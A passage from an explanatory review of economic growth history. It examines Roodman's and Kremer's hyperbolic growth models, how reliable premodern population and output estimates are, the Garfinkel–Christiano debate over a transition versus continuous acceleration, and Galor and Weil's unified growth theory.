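| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.47% |
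| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1990 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1990–2019 | 3.5% | 5.5% |

The equation matches the broad rise in output, but its errors last for centuries. Growth was slower than the equation predicts for most of the period between the year 1 and 1700, faster until 1990 and slower afterwards. Independent shocks should not produce such long runs of errors in the same direction, and a test on Roodman's preferred fit rejects independence (p = 0.007).

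The equation also implies far too much random variation in growth today. Because the shocks grow with the economy, the fitted constants imply that annual growth at the 2019 level of GWP would typically vary by about 10 percentage points either way. Recorded growth from 1951 to 2019 stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. Under the equation's larger shocks, a decade of growth three points below expectation would not be unusual, so the slowdown is weaker evidence against the equation than it would be if the shocks were a realistic size.

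### Several inputs and the possibility of collapse

An equation with one variable leaves open what people reinvest in. Roodman therefore also studied a Cobb-Douglas economy with technology (A), capital (K), population (N), human capital (H, meaning skills and education) and natural resources (R):

Y = A K^0.3 N^0.3 H^0.3 R^0.1

Resources are fixed at first. Each of the other inputs grows when people invest output in it and shrinks through wear, death or forgetting. In Robert Solow's 1950s growth model, population and technology instead grow at fixed rates that the model does not explain, so it settles into steady growth. Roodman found that once output feeds back into every input, steady growth is practically impossible, and the inputs either decay or grow towards infinity.

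He illustrates the acceleration with a simpler example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. People then have four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. All inputs have tripled, and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, growth would not have accelerated.

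The result can hold even if ideas become harder to find. In Roodman's main simulation, each doubling of technology cuts the progress that a given amount of research spending buys by about 30%. When he restated the estimate by Bloom, Jones and colleagues for the modern United States in terms of spending, the cut was almost 90%. In his approximation, B would still be above 0, at about 0.15. The long-run B of 0.55 implies that, as technology advanced, a given amount of spending continued to buy about as much progress, or slightly more. The modern estimate therefore fits the long-run record badly, as with Kremer's population figures.

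Small starting differences can determine whether a simulated economy grows or decays. Roodman ran the simulation twice, with initial levels of technology, capital and human capital that differed by 0.3%. One economy stayed poor permanently, and the other took off around 1800. He picked the starting level to produce that date, so the simulation shows only that such an economy can be almost static for centuries and then accelerate sharply.

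He then let natural resources change as well. They renew themselves by 0.1% a year, as sunlight replenishes plants and soils, but production uses them up:

dR/dt = 0.001R − 0.01Y

Resources accumulate while output is small, and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier. Once output rises sharply, it depletes resources faster than they renew. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, output falls to zero if any input does, so the explosive growth turns into a collapse.

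When Roodman's model includes resource depletion, the feedback that accelerates growth can also produce a peak followed by a crash, so the impossibility of infinite output does not rule out the model. Roodman took the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse. However, he did not fit this version to data, and he chose the rates of depletion and renewal for illustration, so it gives no probability of collapse. People in the model also never respond to scarcity by conserving resources or finding substitutes.

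### Steps or a continuous rise

Hanson's models are more flexible than Roodman's. Each exponential needs a starting level and a doubling time, so the sum of four exponentials has eight free parameters. The version with three modes also has eight, six for the exponentials and a value of p for each of the two transitions. Roodman's equation has four parameters (s, B, δ and σ). But σ describes the shocks, and Hanson did not count the size of his errors as a parameter, so it is fairer to compare eight with three.

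Hanson reported an average error of 1.8% for four exponentials and 1.7% for three modes, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The hyperbola has only three parameters, but that would hardly explain such a large gap if the errors were independent. However, Hanson found fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so the errors are correlated and the 54 data points contain much less information than 54 independent ones would. His hyperbola also had to stay close to the data for two million years, whereas Roodman's equation starts from each recorded figure and has to account only for the change until the next one. Because that task is easier, Roodman's successful fit does not show that a hyperbola describes history better than Hanson's modes do.

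Roodman tested his equation against a single exponential for all 12,000 years and decisively rejected the exponential, which Hanson rejected too. But neither of them directly tested a growth rate that rises in steps against one that rises continuously, on the same data and with a penalty for extra parameters.

The data may be too few to show whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped around 1800. Of Roodman's 36 figures, 24 are for 1700 or earlier, when growth averaged less than 0.2% a year in every period in the table above. Nearly all of the acceleration to modern rates falls within the remaining 12, and it happened only once. Either pattern can pass close to those points. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that a jump is plausible, with the Industrial Revolution as a "phase transition".

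*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain, rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. These amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), which Philippon wrote with Callum Jones and David López-Salido, reports that professional forecasts also fit this pattern better than an exponential one. Between the increases, the growth rate of productivity would slowly fall. Productivity is not total output, so these findings do not directly refute Roodman's equation, but they are another case of steps fitting the last few centuries.

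The decoupling claim concerns output per person, and Roodman's equation does much worse on that than on total output. Fitted to world output per person, it gives B = 1.7, and half of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE reach infinity by about 6800 BCE. Roodman had warned that the equation suits total output better, since output per person depends on both output and population. For most of the 12,000 years, growth in total output was mainly population growth, so the good fit to total output is little evidence of what would happen to living standards if the population stopped growing.

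Extrapolations from recent data have so far been too high. Fitted to data up to 2000, Roodman's equation gave a median singularity date of 2031. Adding another 19 years of data moved it to 2047. Hanson's three-mode version implies growth of about 5.5% a year in the 2010s. Recorded growth was 3.6%, or about 4.3% with De Long's allowance for better products, which was included in the series Hanson used. The sum of four exponentials came closer to recorded growth, at about 4.7%.

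Fitting the equation to separate regional histories would test it better than adding more years to the world series. Roodman considered fitting it to individual continents before they were closely connected. But Eurasia accounts for so much of the world total that its series would add little, and he judged the figures for Africa and for the Americas before European contact too sparse and uncertain to use.

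## How reliable the premodern figures are

Roodman's and Kremer's world totals include the uncertain premodern figures for Africa and the Americas. Adding up uncertain figures gives a reliable total only if their errors are independent and partly cancel. These errors are connected, because most of the population figures come from a single book and researchers derived nearly all of the output figures from the population figures.

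### The atlas behind the population figures

Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) gives the population of most countries at intervals of a century or half-century, in some cases from 400 BCE. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones joked that they had not pulled their figures out of the sky, "Well, not often", and were open about how rough the figures were.

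In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the Yale economist Timothy Guinnane (2021) examined how McEvedy and Jones produced their population estimates. Where they could, they started from the first modern census and worked backwards. This can be accurate if there are good records of births and deaths, as in England from 1541, but few countries have them. For Burma they cite only a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their estimates start in 400 BCE. Elsewhere they borrowed growth rates from neighbouring countries. They give Afghanistan exactly half the population of Iran at every date before 1900, and they give 35% of all countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

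McEvedy and Jones also based some of their population figures on guesses about how many people the farming of the time could support. This is a particular problem for tests of Kremer's model, in which technology determines how many people the land can feed, because those figures automatically agree with that half of the model.

The estimate of world population in the year 1 matters more than the other figures. McEvedy and Jones put it about 100 million below that of the year 1000. They defended the gap because it suited the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Kremer compared growth before the year 1 with growth from then until 1600, to show that growth had risen well before industrialisation. The table repeats his comparison with other figures for the year 1, keeping his 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 545 million in 1600.

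| People in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth per year, 1–1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.032% | 0.106% |
| 170 million (the atlas) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 265 million (same as in the year 1000) | 0.042% | 0.045% |
| 290 million | 0.043% | 0.039% |

At 265 million the acceleration almost disappears, and at 290 million growth slows down. Both figures are plausible. HYDE, a newer database of past population and land use, has error margins of 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 95% in 10,000 BCE. Its compilers set these partly by judgement and added a second set twice as wide. For the year 1, the wider margin is 150%, which puts the lower bound on population below zero.

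Other published series offer little independent confirmation. Newberry compared six of them in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and found that compilers usually make small changes to earlier estimates. HYDE is nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones's atlas before the twentieth century, and the atlas relies heavily on a book from 1948. McEvedy and Jones wrote that their world totals agreed with earlier ones largely because of how they had constructed them. So when Kremer obtained similar results from three other sets of estimates, he was partly retesting the same guesses.

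The evidence for the earliest period is even weaker. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a 2020 review of the data, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. These figures cover four fifths of the time since farming began. McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for dates before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of present-day gorillas.

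Kremer's argument that errors could not explain his result applies only to random errors, and those in the atlas are not random. Borrowed growth rates repeat the same mistake in several countries, and smoothing towards an expected curve removes the jumps and declines that would help distinguish one growth model from another. The rounding also varies, from the nearest 100,000 for small countries to the nearest 25 million for populations above a billion, so errors rise with population. Guinnane concludes that regressions on such data can be biased in either direction. The data therefore support Kremer's model much less than his close fit suggests, though they don't refute it.

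### From population to output

The economic historian Angus Maddison compiled the best-known estimates of income per person before 1800. He used the atlas extensively for population before 1500, but replaced 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Some changes were large. For example, he doubled the estimate for Peru in 1000 and more than doubled the one for what is now the United States in 1500.

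Far less data was available for income than for population. In the version of Maddison's assumptions that De Long used, income per person stayed near subsistence everywhere until 1500. From 1500 to 1820 it grew by 0.2% a year in Western Europe, by 0.1% in Eastern Europe and Latin America, and not at all in Asia and Africa. When income per person is assumed to be constant, a curve that fits population also fits output, so the fit to output is not additional evidence.

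De Long's own model does not assume constant income, but it still depends on population. He measured how income per person had varied with population growth since 1820 and projected the relationship backwards, using Kremer's population figures. Any acceleration in those figures therefore enters his output series twice, once as more people and once as higher income per person. Newberry prefers this series to Maddison's because Maddison assumed the answer, but De Long also had to assume that a relationship from the industrial age held among Stone Age foragers. Hanson fitted his growth modes to a version of the same series.

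Premodern income seems to have changed over time. In the discussion of his review, Garfinkel cites estimates that England's income per person in 1700 was about the same as China's in 1000. In 1700 England was one of the richest countries in Europe, so if the estimates are roughly correct, Chinese income was already well above subsistence in 1000 and did not keep rising afterward. A series that assumes constant income leaves out such periods of prosperity and decline.

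Researchers at the University of Groningen have continued Maddison's work as the Maddison Project, drawing on newer studies of many countries. Their 2020 data do not solve the problem for the world as a whole, because they start only in the year 1 and the regional figures do not add up to a usable total. Newberry found that the sum rises sharply around 1250 and then declines slowly until about 1700, probably because the regions omit different parts of the world at different dates.

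### Radiocarbon, genes and Chinese records

Garfinkel looked for evidence that did not depend on the atlas. The most promising evidence came from radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists can date charcoal, bones and other organic remains by their carbon-14 content. A larger population leaves more remains, so the number of dated finds from each period gives a rough index of population.

The index makes early populations look too small because older remains have had longer to decay. It can also mislead because excavators study some periods more than others, and because farmers leave different remains from the same number of foragers. Simulations suggest that archaeologists usually have far too few dates to distinguish a real change in population from statistical noise.

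Most of the radiocarbon graphs that Garfinkel examined show large, concentrated rises followed by level or even declining populations, rather than steady acceleration. The archaeologists often attribute these rises to the start of intensive farming in the region. Over the few thousand years containing such a rise, growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. If the growth rate were proportional to world population, it should have been many times lower in the earlier periods, when there were far fewer people. However, these figures are regional, and farming began at different times in different places, so sharp regional rises could add up to a smoother curve for the world.

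Garfinkel relied on published graphs and did not analyze the radiocarbon data statistically. A colleague did that analysis in a master's thesis and found a few jumps, long stagnation and no clear relationship between population and growth until the last few centuries. China's population, for example, seemed to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. The colleague warned that much of the thesis was rushed, so it supports Garfinkel's reading only weakly.

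Newer radiocarbon work has not settled the matter either. In North and South America, the number of dates often rises roughly exponentially over about the last 10,000 years, even where people remained hunter-gatherers. A constant growth rate would produce this pattern, but so would the steady loss of older remains from a population that grew more slowly. Different population histories can also leave the same distribution of dates, and archaeologists have developed methods to deal with this problem. One team applied such a method to the Maya city of Tikal by combining radiocarbon dates with other archaeological evidence. This may improve the estimates for well-studied sites, but it is far from providing a new series for the world.

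Genetic data are even harder to use. Geneticists use the genetic diversity of living or ancient people to estimate an "effective population size", a measure of how much genetic variation a population passes on. For humans it is around 10,000, far below the number of people alive. It can fall while the population rises. If a group with better farming replaces another, for example, the total population may grow even though much of the earlier diversity is lost. After a commenter explained this, Garfinkel agreed that the genetic data are probably useless for estimating growth in total population.

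China has the longest series of population counts, with census totals from the year 2 onwards. But modern estimates for some dates differ by as much as 200 million people, and historians have tended to smooth out the rises and falls in the official counts. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. A rise in population also need not reflect faster invention. China's population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, but Garfinkel attributes this largely to wider markets and to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which farmers could grow on poor land. He cites one set of estimates in which real income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840.

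### A single rise in growth

Garfinkel also fitted the equation with the exponent B to the standard population figures, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one date at a time. B was not significantly above 0 until the data reached about 1750, though it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, the plausible range was very wide, from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Population rose about 150-fold over the period, so the growth rate would have risen twelvefold with B = 0.5 and fallen by almost two thirds with B = −0.2.

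When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly above 0 for most of the starting data, but mainly because growth was very slow between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that interval, B was again indistinguishable from 0 until about the Industrial Revolution. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before industrialisation, an exponential also fitted better than a hyperbola with B = 1. Garfinkel did not rely much on these results because he did not trust the data.

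More generally, he argues that when a fit includes the last three centuries, a positive B could reflect either a continuous feedback or a single transition. If an economy did not grow at all before 1700 and grew by exactly 2% a year afterwards, a regression over the whole period would find B significantly above 0, even though the growth rate had changed only once, for reasons unrelated to the economy's size.

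Garfinkel concluded that a one-off rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution is at least as consistent with the evidence as a long hyperbolic trend. He did not claim to have established it, and thought earlier growth had most likely been irregular, with some rough upper limit. In an addendum he gave further reasons to find a transition plausible. Most prominent economic historians describe such a transition. China had something like 30 times Britain's population, but an extremely disproportionate share of the important inventions came from Britain. Premodern economies also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, and coal removed that limit on energy.

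The industrial revolution began in Britain, although China had about thirty times as many people. Kremer's model can accommodate this because it ties invention to the population of the world, not of each country, and a large random element could explain why the revolution began in Britain. But if chance can outweigh a thirtyfold difference in population, population size is of limited use for explaining when growth accelerated.

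### Replies from Christiano and Roodman

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were very unreliable, and noted that an error by a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 was enough to undermine the comparison with earlier growth. But he argued that discarding these figures removes evidence on both sides, because they show growth that was faster than before the year 1, which supports continuous acceleration, but slower than Roodman's equation predicts, which counts against it. Without them, he argued, we should return to whichever view seemed more likely at the start.

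Christiano thought continuous acceleration more likely than separate jumps for two reasons. The better-measured period after 1500 shows growth accelerating over several centuries, and three simple exponentials fit it badly. A model with separate jumps also has more parameters, so it can fit the data more closely even if it is wrong. He also didn't think the radiocarbon graphs contradicted continuous acceleration, because when he simulated growth with random shocks, individual histories often looked like two exponentials joined together.

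Garfinkel replied that a transition need not be sudden. If it took a few centuries, growth would also rise gradually after 1500 on his account. He added that population figures for much of the world are guesswork even for 1500 to 1800, and that the arrival of American crops was a single ecological event. The evidence for the effect of those crops also depends partly on the atlas. When Guinnane reran a well-known study of potatoes and population growth in the Old World without the African countries, the estimated effect was no longer statistically significant. About three quarters of the African country figures came from dividing up the atlas's regional totals.

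The acceleration after 1500 is therefore good evidence against an instantaneous jump, but not against a slow transition. Christiano's argument about parameters is stronger, because a transition of unknown cause and length can be adjusted to fit many histories. But simplicity is a weak guide here, because we have independent reasons to think that foraging, farming and industrial economies worked differently, and Roodman's simpler equation makes errors that last for centuries.

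Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Evidence against B = 1 matters for Kremer's theory, but any B above 0, including Roodman's own estimate, still leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed and explained that he had tested B = 1 on the radiocarbon graphs partly because they were too crude to distinguish smaller values from 0. His range for the data up to 1700 has the same limitation. It excludes Kremer's value but allows a B of 0.3 or 0.4, which would still make growth hyperbolic.

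Roodman also criticized the lack of an explicit model of the errors, which is needed to measure how much worse one curve fits than another. But he was open to the idea that growth had accelerated in episodes, and called the radiocarbon evidence his favourite part of the review. Roodman (2026) still gives 2047 as the median date of the explosion. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a response to the same debate, describes the historical data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

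The disagreement affects forecasts less than one might expect. Garfinkel conceded that if growth has jumped twice in history, simple extrapolation could put the probability of another jump above 50%. This is lower than Roodman's equation implies, but far from a prediction of steady growth. Christiano thought that history justifies only a "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will soon accelerate, and that the state of technology is a better guide.

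### English productivity since 1250

England has unusually good records of wages, prices and population. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870 without assuming subsistence income. Wages alone would be a misleading measure of productivity because plagues killed so many people, and a smaller population raises income per person even if technology stays the same. In Kremer's equation for output per person, with a land share of one third, halving the population raises income per person by 26%.

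*When Did Growth Begin?* finds no productivity growth before 1600. Growth then averaged 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. These rates are low by modern standards. At 2% a decade, productivity takes about 350 years to double. The exact rates are uncertain and differ between drafts. The first draft, quoted in a 2021 Marginal Revolution post of the same title, had 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810. Another draft had 3% from 1600 to 1760 and 6% from 1770 to 1860. In all three versions, growth starts in 1600 and later accelerates.

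This sequence fits a transition that took two or three centuries and began long before steam power mattered much. It also roughly matches Philippon's finding that productivity began to rise by larger amounts around 1650 and again around 1830. But it does not rule out a weak feedback in earlier centuries. World population grew by about 0.12% a year between 1000 and 1600, according to the figures Kremer used. With a land share of one third, his model implies technology growth of only 0.4% a decade, or about 15% over the 350 years before 1600. A rise that small would be hard to distinguish from zero in one country's wages, and England's own rise could easily have been smaller.

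The English evidence also weakens the assumption of constant subsistence income. Bouscasse and colleagues find that population growth pushed wages down, which explains why real wages stagnated in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries despite rising productivity. But the effect was weak enough for wages to stay away from their long-run level for long periods, even before industrialisation. Income per person could therefore change for generations, so population figures are a poor substitute for output figures.

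They also attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, and less of it to faster productivity growth. In Kremer's model, if land's share fell from one third to one tenth, the population could grow ten times as fast as technology, instead of three times, without becoming poorer. Output could therefore accelerate as people moved from farming into manufacturing, even if nobody invented things any faster. A researcher who fitted a curve only to total output would attribute that acceleration to the size of the economy.

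## Unified growth theory and the demographic transition

Population growth held English wages down into the early nineteenth century. Late in that century, birth rates in Western Europe began to fall, and most later growth in output went into higher income per person. Kremer assumed this change rather than explaining it. In his model, population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with income in rich ones.

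Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, tried to derive the change instead of assuming it. Their model, published in final form in 2000, starts in Malthusian stagnation and leaves it without an outside shock. Oded Galor later called models that cover the whole process "unified growth theory."

### Three regimes

Galor and Weil divide economic history into three regimes.

| Regime | Technology | Income per person | Population growth when income rises |
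|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Improves very slowly | Roughly constant | Rises |
| Post-Malthusian | Improves faster | Rises slowly | Rises |
| Modern | Improves quickly | Rises quickly | Falls |

The European figures they cite show the middle regime. Europe's total output grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1820. Population growth accounted for two thirds of the increase in both periods, so income per person grew by only 0.1% and then 0.2% a year. Population growth was 40% as large as output growth between 1820 and 1870, and 20% as large between 1929 and 1990.

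Fertility rose in most of Western Europe until the second half of the nineteenth century, mainly because more people married. It peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. Annual births per 1,000 English women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born between 1801 and 1805 to 5.2 years for those born in the mid-1850s and 9.1 years for those born around 1900.

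### The model step by step

The model counts time in generations. Each child has a single parent, so an average of one child per adult keeps the population constant. Output depends on land and skilled labour:

Y = H^α (AX)^(1−α)

X is the fixed amount of land and A is technology, which makes land more productive. H is the number of workers, L, multiplied by the skill of each worker, h. The model leaves out machines, and nobody owns the land, so workers receive the whole output. Output per worker is

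y = h^α x^(1−α), where x = AX/L

Galor and Weil call x "effective resources per worker". It rises only if technology grows faster than the population.

Technology improves faster when there are more workers and when they are better educated:

gₜ₊₁ = g(eₜ, Lₜ)

Here g is the growth rate of technology from one generation to the next and e is education per person. Both effects have diminishing returns, and technology improves a little even if nobody has any education.

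A child's later skill depends on education and on how fast technology changes:

hₜ₊₁ = h(eₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁)

Education raises children's skill and reduces how much of it they lose when technological change makes what they learned by watching their parents out of date. Galor and Weil took this idea from the economist Theodore Schultz, who argued that farmers whose methods have not changed for generations gain little from school, while farmers facing new seeds and tools need to judge which ones work. A later study of India's Green Revolution, when farmers adopted new crop varieties, found that the return to schooling rose and enrolment followed.

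Parents care about their own consumption, c, and about the total future income of their n children:

u = c^(1−γ) (wnh)^γ

In this equation w is the wage per unit of skill when the children grow up, h is the skill of each child, and γ is the weight that parents place on children. Raising a child takes a share q of the parent's time, plus a share k for each unit of education. Parents also need a minimum consumption, c̃, to survive. If z is what a parent could earn by working full time, the best choice satisfies

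n(q + ke) = γ, if z is above c̃/(1−γ)

n(q + ke) = 1 − c̃/z, if z is below that level

The left side is the share of time that parents spend on children. Poor parents work as long as they must to survive and spend the rest of their time on children, so higher income lets them have more children. Above the threshold, parents spend the constant share γ, and further increases in income don't affect the number of children.

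The speed of technological change, g, alone determines how parents divide this time between having more children and educating them. Income has no effect, which is the main difference from older explanations, in which parents choose smaller families because they have become rich. Below some rate, ĝ, schooling is not worth the time it takes, and e is zero. Above ĝ, education rises with g, each child takes more time, and parents have fewer children.

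Suppose γ is 0.2 and an uneducated child takes 10% of a parent's time. A parent who must work 90% of the time to survive has one child. If wages rise until working 80% of the time is enough, the parent has two children, and would not have a third if wages rose further. If technological change then makes it worthwhile to give each child an education that doubles the time required, the parent has only one child.

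### From stagnation to modern growth

An economy with a small population starts in the Malthusian regime. It has few people to invent things, so g is below ĝ and parents do not educate their children. As in Kremer's model, population growth absorbs each improvement in technology, and a larger population invents faster. The population grows at the same rate as technology, and g slowly rises.

At intermediate population sizes, the economy could settle in either of two stable states. One has no schooling and slow technological change, and the other has a lot of schooling and fast technological change. The economy stays in the first because it began there. Once the population is large enough to push the rate of technological change, g, past the threshold ĝ without any schooling, the first state no longer exists. Parents begin to educate their children, educated workers speed up technological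 change, and faster change makes education more valuable. A gradual increase in population can therefore lead to a fairly rapid transition.

For a while population growth rises too. Parents are still below the income threshold, so higher wages give them more time for children, which outweighs the effect of the small amount of schooling. Once their income passes the threshold, only the effect of schooling remains, and birth rates fall. The table illustrates the sequence with γ = 0.2 and invented rates of technological growth.

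| Regime | Technology growth per generation | Time per child | Time spent on children | Children per parent | Growth of x per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | 2% | 10% | 10.2% | 1.02 | 0% |
| Post-Malthusian | 30% | 12% | 15% | 1.25 | 4% |
| Modern | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 60% |

In the Malthusian row, the additional people absorb the entire gain from technology. In the modern row they absorb none of it.

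Measured income per person stays at subsistence in the model's middle regime, a simplification that matters when comparing the model with data. This happens because parents use all their spare time to raise and teach children, which national accounts do not count. Galor and Weil note that measured income would rise if parents paid schools to do the teaching. The model also leaves out child deaths, although falling mortality caused much of the actual rise in population. A newborn in England could expect to live 33 years in the 1740s and 40 years a century later. In France the gain over the same century was even larger, from 25 years to 40.

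### How the theory differs from hyperbolic growth

Both theories contain the loop between population and technology. In the Malthusian regime of Galor and Weil's model, population and output grow at the rate g(0, L), which increases with the population L. If the rate were proportional to L, as Kremer assumed, B would be 1. Because of diminishing returns, doubling the population less than doubles the growth rate, so B is between 0 and 1. This regime is consistent with the looser versions of the hyperbolic growth hypothesis but not with the strict one.

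In a hyperbolic equation, the same law holds until the singularity, so something outside the equation has to stop the growth. In unified growth theory, by contrast, the loop itself produces the technological change that leads parents to have fewer children, which ends the link from higher income to a larger population. Even if schooling never became worthwhile, the model would not reach infinity at a finite date, because a parent can have at most γ/q children. In the example above, that limit is two, so the population can at most double each generation.

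The long-run growth rate then depends on the population. If the population is constant, technology and output per person grow at a constant rate, and B is 0. If it keeps growing, technological progress keeps accelerating, and if it shrinks, progress slows. Galor and Weil make no firm prediction about which will happen. They add that if technology depends on the growth of the population instead of its size, as Jones argued, both growth rates settle at constant values.

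Weak historical evidence for hyperbolic growth does not refute unified growth theory. The population figures in Galor's review *Unified Growth Theory* (2024, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2025) imply growth of 0.044% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.045% a year over the following thousand years. These nearly equal rates do not support B near 1.

The theory could work without the effect of population size. Galor and Weil point out that if the return to schooling depended on the level of technology instead of its speed of change, even a constant population would eventually start educating its children. They did not adopt this assumption because it implies that new technology always favoured skilled workers, which was not true of parts of the Industrial Revolution.

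Galor's review gives equal weight to another loop, which he developed with Omer Moav. In this loop, parents who invested more in each child had richer children and, in Malthusian conditions, more surviving descendants. Their attitudes spread, by upbringing or by inheritance, and sped up technological progress. The main evidence comes from the genealogies of nearly half a million descendants of European settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. After four generations, founders with a moderate number of children had more descendants than the most fertile ones, because their children were more likely to survive, marry and learn to read. The genealogies show that smaller families had an advantage in a colony with abundant land, but not that the same advantage existed in crowded societies or that it made anyone more inventive.

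The demographic transition also shows that very fast growth can end without a collapse. *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model* calls this encouraging, but warns that other systems growing in the same way need not level off so gently. Unified growth theory supports the warning, because it holds that population growth slowed when parents chose to have fewer children, and nothing comparable need apply to other quantities, such as the stock of machines.

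### Technology and population density before 1500

If the Malthusian part of the theory is right, better technology before industrialisation should have increased population but not income per person. Quamrul Ashraf and Galor tested this in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measured technology by how long ago farming began in a region. Because another factor could have caused both early farming and later population density, they also used the number of local wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication, which affected when farming began but, by assumption, did not otherwise affect population density thousands of years later.

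Ashraf and Galor found that an earlier start to farming and more productive land significantly raised population density but had no significant effect on income per person. The data make this evidence weaker than the study's design suggests. The population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and the income figures, which cover far fewer countries, come from Maddison. Both sets of figures are based partly on the assumption of Malthusian conditions, so an analysis of them was always likely to find that technology affected population but not income.

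Evidence on shorter periods within single countries is more reliable. Marriage rates in England rose and fell with real wages between 1551 and 1801, and the Black Death led to higher wages and then faster population growth. Galor's review also cites a study of 17 countries from 900 to 1870 and research on England, China, Germany, Italy, Spain and Scandinavia. But these responses could be slow. Bouscasse and colleagues found that English wages could stay away from their long-run level for generations, which would mean the Malthusian regime was less stagnant than the model implies.

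### Number and education of children

The theory also requires that parents who educate their children more have fewer of them. A correlation between family size and schooling would be weak evidence of this, because poverty or religion could affect both. Researchers have therefore looked for circumstances that changed only one of the two.

- In Prussia, Becker, Cinnirella and Woessmann compared 334 counties in 1849. They used the ratio of men to women to isolate differences in fertility, and used inequality in land ownership and the distance to Wittenberg, where the Reformation began, to isolate differences in education. They found that more children meant less education and that more education meant fewer children. Education in 1849 also predicted how far fertility fell between 1880 and 1905.
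- In the American South, Bleakley and Lange studied the campaign against hookworm from about 1910. The parasite made children tired and slow to learn, so removing it made schooling more worthwhile. Schooling rose and fertility fell in the areas where infection had been common.
- In England, Klemp and Weisdorf used the time between a couple's marriage and first birth as a sign of how easily they conceived. Couples who conceived less easily had fewer children, and those children were more likely to be literate and to work in skilled occupations.

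*Education rather than age structure brings demographic dividend* cites the Prussian results, and similar ones for Ireland, as confirmation that education and fertility affected each other. The trade-off between family size and education is less clear in England, the first country to industrialise. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins, in *The Child Quality-Quantity Tradeoff, England, 1780–1879*, found that the number of siblings had little effect on education or occupation. Couples then did little to limit births within marriage, so family size was largely a matter of chance, which makes this a fair test of its effect.

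Even a clear trade-off would support only one step of the theory, that parents would have fewer children if education became more valuable. It would not show that faster technological change made education more valuable in the 1870s.

### The fall in world population growth

The transition began in Europe and spread to most of the world during the twentieth century. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* describes the usual sequence, in which mortality declines first, making the population grow quickly, and fertility declines later. Demographers distinguish the fall in fertility to about two children per woman from a further fall below that level, which accompanies later childbearing, fewer marriages and more education.

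World population growth peaked in the 1960s. An often-quoted estimate is 2.1% a year in 1968, though some newer estimates put the peak a few years earlier and slightly higher. Growth has since fallen below 1% a year. Kremer's regression line gives about 1.8% for the 3.5 billion people of 1968, close to the recorded rate, but 4.3% for today's 8.3 billion, so the relationship between population size and growth stopped holding within a single lifetime.

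Unified growth theory explains the later transitions less well than the European one. Galor and Weil state that their model does not fully apply to countries developing today, because these can import technology whatever the size of their populations. They can also import medicine, so population in some very poor countries has grown much faster than it ever did in Europe. Galor has since argued that trade delayed the transition in poorer countries because they specialised in goods that unskilled workers could make, while industrial countries specialised in goods that required skill, which encouraged schooling there. Trade would then have affected the timing in both groups, but it does not explain why fertility also fell quickly in many countries that were still poor.

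### Disputes over the cause

The timing of schooling in England is an obvious problem for unified growth theory. Productivity growth began around 1600, but people born around 1800 still had little more than two years of school. In *Human Capital Formation during the First Industrial Revolution* (2020), de Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf compared English counties by the number of steam engines installed by 1800. They used the location of coal-bearing rock to separate the effect of the engines from other differences between counties. More engines meant more skilled workers but lower literacy and school enrolment.

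Galor's review cites this study as evidence that technology and skill went together, and the result for skilled workers supports that. The result for literacy fits the model less well, because in the model schooling leads parents to have fewer children. The theory's defenders can reply that early growth comes from a larger population and that demand for schooling rises only later. This matches English history, where fertility did not fall until after 1871. This reply also means that education cannot explain why English growth started.

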